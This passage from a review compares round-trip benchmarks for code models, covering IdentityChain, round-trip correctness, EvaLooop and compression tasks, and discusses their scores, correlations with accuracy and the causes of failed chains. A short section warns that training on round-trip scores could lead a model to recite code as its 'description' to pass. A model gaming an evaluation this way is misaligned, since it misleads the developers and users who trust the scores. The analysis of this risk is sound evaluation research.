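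Min and colleagues suggest investigating whether the weaknesses come from gaps in the training data. They also propose two possible remedies, neither of which they tested. If a model is clearly worse at either writing or describing code, they suggest training it more on the weaker task. If it is about equally good at both, they think training it on pairs of programs and descriptions that it wrote itself might help.

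## What later experiments say about self-consistency and accuracy

Min and colleagues concluded that self-consistency is distinct from accuracy. Soon after, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) at Google DeepMind reported a result that seems to contradict this. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, they found that a model's success at round trips closely follows its Pass@1.

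### Does a round trip measure more than accuracy?

Round-trip correctness (RTC) starts from a program that a person wrote. The model describes the program and then writes code from its own description, and unit tests check whether the new code works. For an original program $x$, the score is

$$RTC(x) \approx \frac{1}{N_f N_b}\sum_{y}\sum_{\hat{x}} sim(\hat{x}, x),$$

where $N_f$ is the number of descriptions $y$, $N_b$ is the number of programs $\hat{x}$ written from each description, and $sim$ is 1 if the new program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. Allamanis and colleagues sampled three descriptions of each program and one new program from each description. A program that survives one of its three round trips therefore scores 1/3, whereas IdentityChain normally gives a model a single greedy attempt.

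On HumanEval, they removed the docstrings and used the benchmark's own solutions as the starting programs. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Pass@1 | RTC | Rebuilt without a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 75.6 | 40.2 | 9.8 |
| Gemini Pro | 63.4 | 34.8 | 15.2 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.3 | 31.7 | 11.0 |
| PaLM 2-S* | 37.6 | 18.3 | 8.5 |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4 | 18.9 | 15.2 |
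| PaLM 2-S+ | 29.3 | 10.6 | 7.3 |
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5 | 8.3 | 8.5 |

The correlation between Pass@1 and RTC is 0.96. Model size alone doesn't explain it, because the three PaLM 2 models have the same number of parameters and still rank in the same order on both scores.

The last column shows a control in which the model received only the comment "TODO: Implement." in place of its description. Gemini Pro still rebuilt about 15% of the functions, probably because their names and inputs revealed the task. IdentityChain renames functions, which removes much of that clue.

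Allamanis and colleagues contrast their correlation with Min and colleagues' claim that self-consistency is separate from accuracy. They also point out that IdentityChain needs problems with human-written descriptions, while RTC can start from any code that has tests. They applied RTC to 5,961 pieces of code from 58 open-source Python projects, and the scores of two Gemini models varied widely across projects. HumanEval cannot show that variation because its problems are short and self-contained.

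The two claims are compatible. In IdentityChain's published scores for its thirteen models, Pass@1 and SC5 are also highly correlated, at 0.92 on HumanEval+ and 0.93 on MBPP. With so few models in each study, the difference between 0.92 and 0.96 means little. A high correlation is also easy to get when the models range from very weak to very strong, and Pass@1 here ranges from 11% to 81% on HumanEval+. Among the nine open models, which each solved at most 36% of the HumanEval+ problems, the correlation drops to 0.51 (0.71 on MBPP). Correlations usually shrink over a narrower range, but that range is often the relevant one because people choosing a model are often comparing similar ones.

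Two versions of Code Llama 13B had similar accuracy on HumanEval+ but very different self-consistency. The foundation model solved 58 problems and the instruction-tuned version 50, a gap that chance could explain, but the foundation model was self-consistent on only 23 problems and the instruction-tuned version on 54. On MBPP they were almost equal, at 108 and 110. So although accuracy gives a good rough idea of how self-consistent a model will be, it can't show which of two similarly accurate models is more self-consistent.

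The two tests also measure somewhat different things. RTC always starts with a correct program, so a model has to preserve correct behavior, and the last step is the task that Pass@1 measures. SC5 also covers wrong programs, so it can diverge more from accuracy.

### Descriptions that copy the code

In both tests, a model can complete a perfect round trip by reciting a program's code when asked to describe it, then copying the code back. Allamanis and colleagues think this is unlikely with ordinary training but warn that it could arise naturally if developers trained a model to maximize its round-trip score. Min and colleagues suggest that developers train a model on its own pairs of programs and descriptions. Selecting those pairs by whether the round trip succeeded could reward descriptions that merely restate the code.

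Allamanis and colleagues limited descriptions to 128 characters so that models had to condense what they understood and wordier models gained no advantage. The limit also prevents models from simply repeating the code, except for the shortest functions. But a long list of special cases won't fit in 128 characters, which may be one reason every model's RTC was well below its Pass@1. They themselves point to errors in the descriptions and to the loss of the input-output examples in HumanEval's docstrings.

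Partial recitation already happens without any such training. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *SONAR*, grade code summaries by having other models rebuild the code from them. If the rebuilt programs all resemble one another, the summary probably specified the implementation, and it gets a low score for abstraction. Most recent models scored low on this measure, and Gemini 2.5 Flash often listed a function's steps, reusing words from the code.

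### Stopping at the first wrong program

*EVALOOOP* describes a stricter test, called EvaLooop, that requires every program in a chain to be correct. It uses MBPP Plus, a version of MBPP with 35 times as many tests. The model writes a program and, if it passes, describes it and writes another from the description. The chain ends when a program fails a test or after ten loops. The score, Average Sustainable Loops (ASL), is

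$$ASL = \frac{1}{10\,T}\sum_{i=1}^{10} n_i \, i^2 \, s_i,$$

where $T$ is the number of problems, $n_i$ is the number on which the model lasts exactly $i$ loops, and $s_i$ is a factor between 0 and 1. This factor depends on how similar GPT-4 Turbo judges the last successful prompt to be to the one that led to failure. It matters mainly for short chains, because each earlier successful loop counts as a similarity of 1.

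ASL squares $i$, which gives long chains much more weight, so it is not an average number of loops despite its name. Ignoring $s_i$, a problem scores 0.1 points before averaging if the model lasts one loop, 2.5 if it lasts five, and 10 if it lasts all ten, so the maximum ASL is 10. A model that lasted five loops on every problem would score 2.5, but one that lasted ten loops on half of them and failed the rest immediately would score 5.

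A problem adds nothing if the first program fails, so ASL cannot exceed ten times Pass@1. Comparing a model's score with that ceiling helps to separate how well it lasts from how well it starts:

| Model | Pass@1 | ASL | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 78.9% | 7.69 | 97% |
| o4-mini | 81.8% | 7.32 | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 2.64 | 45% |

OpenAI's o4-mini solved more problems at first, but Alibaba's Qwen3 kept more of its successes.

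EvaLooop ranked 96 models, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 first, with a score of 7.79. The share of problems with a passing program typically fell by 2.65 to 47.62 percentage points within ten loops. 88 of the 96 models ranked differently than they did by Pass@1. The average change across all 96 was 6.9 places, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout fell 29 places.

In a long list with closely spaced scores, a small difference can move a model several places, so a large change in rank doesn't necessarily mean a sharp break between accuracy and self-consistency. Comparing pairs of models is more informative, and nearly one in ten pairs swapped order. As with IdentityChain, accuracy predicts most of the ranking, but there are real exceptions.

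The newest models in the ranking are from mid-2025. The same paper's analysis of failed chains includes some later ones, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Dristi and Dwyer include Kimi K2.5. The evidence does not show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

EvaLooop is more lenient than IdentityChain in one respect, because it has models write each summary in the format of the original problem. In an example with OpenAI's o3-mini, the prompt in the fifth loop still contains the function name `check_Consecutive` and a sample test. The name or the test can supply information missing from the description, so some faulty descriptions probably go unnoticed.

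### The objection about consistent errors

*EVALOOOP* criticizes IdentityChain for rewarding models that repeat their mistakes. One MBPP problem is to find the element that appears only once in a sorted list. A model wrote two programs with the same faulty search, so their outputs matched. IdentityChain would count the model as self-consistent, while EvaLooop stops at the first program.

This description fits SC but not SSC, which requires the first program to be correct. If the later programs' outputs match the first program's, they must pass the tests too. SSC5 and EvaLooop therefore apply almost the same standard to the first six programs. EvaLooop adds more tests and longer chains. The extra tests matter in the search example because the flaw appears only on lists with several unique elements. The program might have passed the three tests per problem that Min and colleagues used for MBPP,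 in which case SSC would have missed the flaw too.

*EVALOOOP* also lists IdentityChain as a single round trip. That is true of RTC, but Min and colleagues ran chains of five.

A related method gives some idea of how common shared errors are. In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) sampled ten programs for each task and checked whether they behaved differently, since at least one of two conflicting programs must be wrong. Disagreement revealed about two-thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors, and ranking 16 models by disagreement gave an order similar to Pass@1's. But on MBPP tasks with no disagreement, the programs gave wrong outputs 19% of the time on average.

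### What a broken chain shows

A failed chain in IdentityChain does not show whether the model described its code badly, failed to follow a good description, or wrote an ambiguous description.

EvaLooop tried to separate these causes by having GPT-5.2 sort 5,487 failures from the second loop onward according to whether the description still specified the original task. In 62.7% of cases it did, and the model being tested had failed to write a correct program from it. In the other 37.3%, the description had lost a requirement, become ambiguous or changed the logic. If that split is roughly right, the typical broken chain resembles the GPT-3.5 example that opens *Beyond Accuracy*.

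The exact split depends on how strictly GPT-5.2 judged the descriptions, and *EVALOOOP* reports no human check of this sorting. The o3-mini example shows how hard the judgment can be. The model's first program accepts only consecutive integers with no duplicates. By the fifth loop, the model describes the task as checking whether a list "contains an unbroken sequence of consecutive integers" from its minimum to its maximum. The program written from that description returns True for [1, 2, 2, 3], while the first program returns False. *EVALOOOP* calls the new description equivalent to the original and the new program a mistake. But the description doesn't mention duplicates, so the program is a reasonable reading of it.

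Even a correct description can make a task harder. The developers picked 46 problems on which at least five of 27 closed models had failed in later loops. For each problem, they chose the model-written description closest to the original and gave it to 30 strong models. On one problem, 18 of the 30 solved the original version but failed the reworded one. In 19 of the 46 problems, the new description specified a method, such as "Kadane's algorithm" where the original only required the largest sum. Another 17 used more formal or mathematical language. The remaining ten had subtler changes, such as the loss of a useful hint.

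Because the developers chose problems that had already caused failures, these results do not show how often rewording does harm. Rewording can also help, as on another problem where six models failed only the original version, though eight failed only the new one. Some broken chains may therefore reflect little more than a model's sensitivity to wording, which is a weakness but not evidence that the model misunderstood its own code.

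This adds to the doubts about SC1 as a measure of code summarization. Errors in rebuilding the code seem to be common, and they lower some models' scores more than others, because a model that is weak at writing code may fail to use a summary that a stronger model could follow. SC1 is better understood as a combined score for describing and writing code.

One remedy is to have one model rebuild the code from all the summaries. Dristi and Dwyer use Gemini 2.5 Flash for this. On 84 pairs of summaries where two human judges agreed which was more correct, their method chose the same summary as the judges 96% of the time. A drawback, which Allamanis and colleagues raised when they decided against mixing models, is that a description that works for one model may confuse another. Using a separate model also means no longer testing whether a model can work from its own words, which is the original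 aim of IdentityChain.

### Round trips without natural language

*Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) introduces RoundTripCodeEval, a round-trip test that contains no descriptions, so ambiguous descriptions cannot explain failures. It uses four compression algorithms that lose no information. The simplest, run-length encoding, turns "aaabbbcc" into "a3b3c2", and decoding must recover the original string exactly.

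The model sees the code for either the encoder or the decoder and must predict a result without running the code. In two of the four tasks, it follows the code it sees, either encoding data with the encoder or decoding data with the decoder. In the other two, it must work out the reverse operation, such as decoding a string when it has only the encoder's code. The benchmark applies these tasks to 250 inputs, including log files, configuration files and tables.

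Maveli and colleagues tested 15 models with between 1 and 33 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models. They counted an input as solved if at least one of five attempts was exactly right. These are the results for QwQ-32B, the strongest model overall, when it had the code for the operation it was performing:

| Algorithm | Encoding | Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Run-length encoding | 57.6% | 53.2% |
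| Lempel–Ziv–Welch | 18.0% | 12.6% |
| Arithmetic coding | 27.6% | 2.3% |
| Huffman coding | 0.0% | 7.9% |

None of the 15 models encoded a single input correctly from the Huffman encoder's code.

According to the paper's abstract, models often pass the separate tasks but fail the combined round trip. The results section gives only separate scores for the four tasks. With run-length encoding, QwQ-32B could have both encoded and decoded anywhere from 10.8% to 53.2% of inputs, depending on how much its successes on the two tasks overlap. With arithmetic coding, it could have done both for at most 2.3%.

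Vague wording cannot explain these failures, but a model may fail without misunderstanding the algorithm, because a single slip in a long calculation makes the whole answer wrong. On Lempel–Ziv–Welch encoding, for instance, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was exactly right in only 4.6% of attempts, although its answers were on average 64% similar to the correct ones. Of the weaknesses that Min and colleagues identified, the test comes closest to measuring the third, difficulty predicting what code will do. It provides little evidence about whether a model can describe a program in words.

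To improve the results, Maveli and colleagues also had QwQ-32B criticize and revise its answers on arithmetic coding, which helped in the first round but made little difference in the second. Training it on worked explanations of the algorithms' steps helped more. At a temperature of 0.2, its success rate rose to 80.0% for run-length encoding and 76.5% for run-length decoding. Arithmetic encoding rose to 78.6%, but arithmetic decoding reached only 30.8%, and Huffman encoding stayed at zero.
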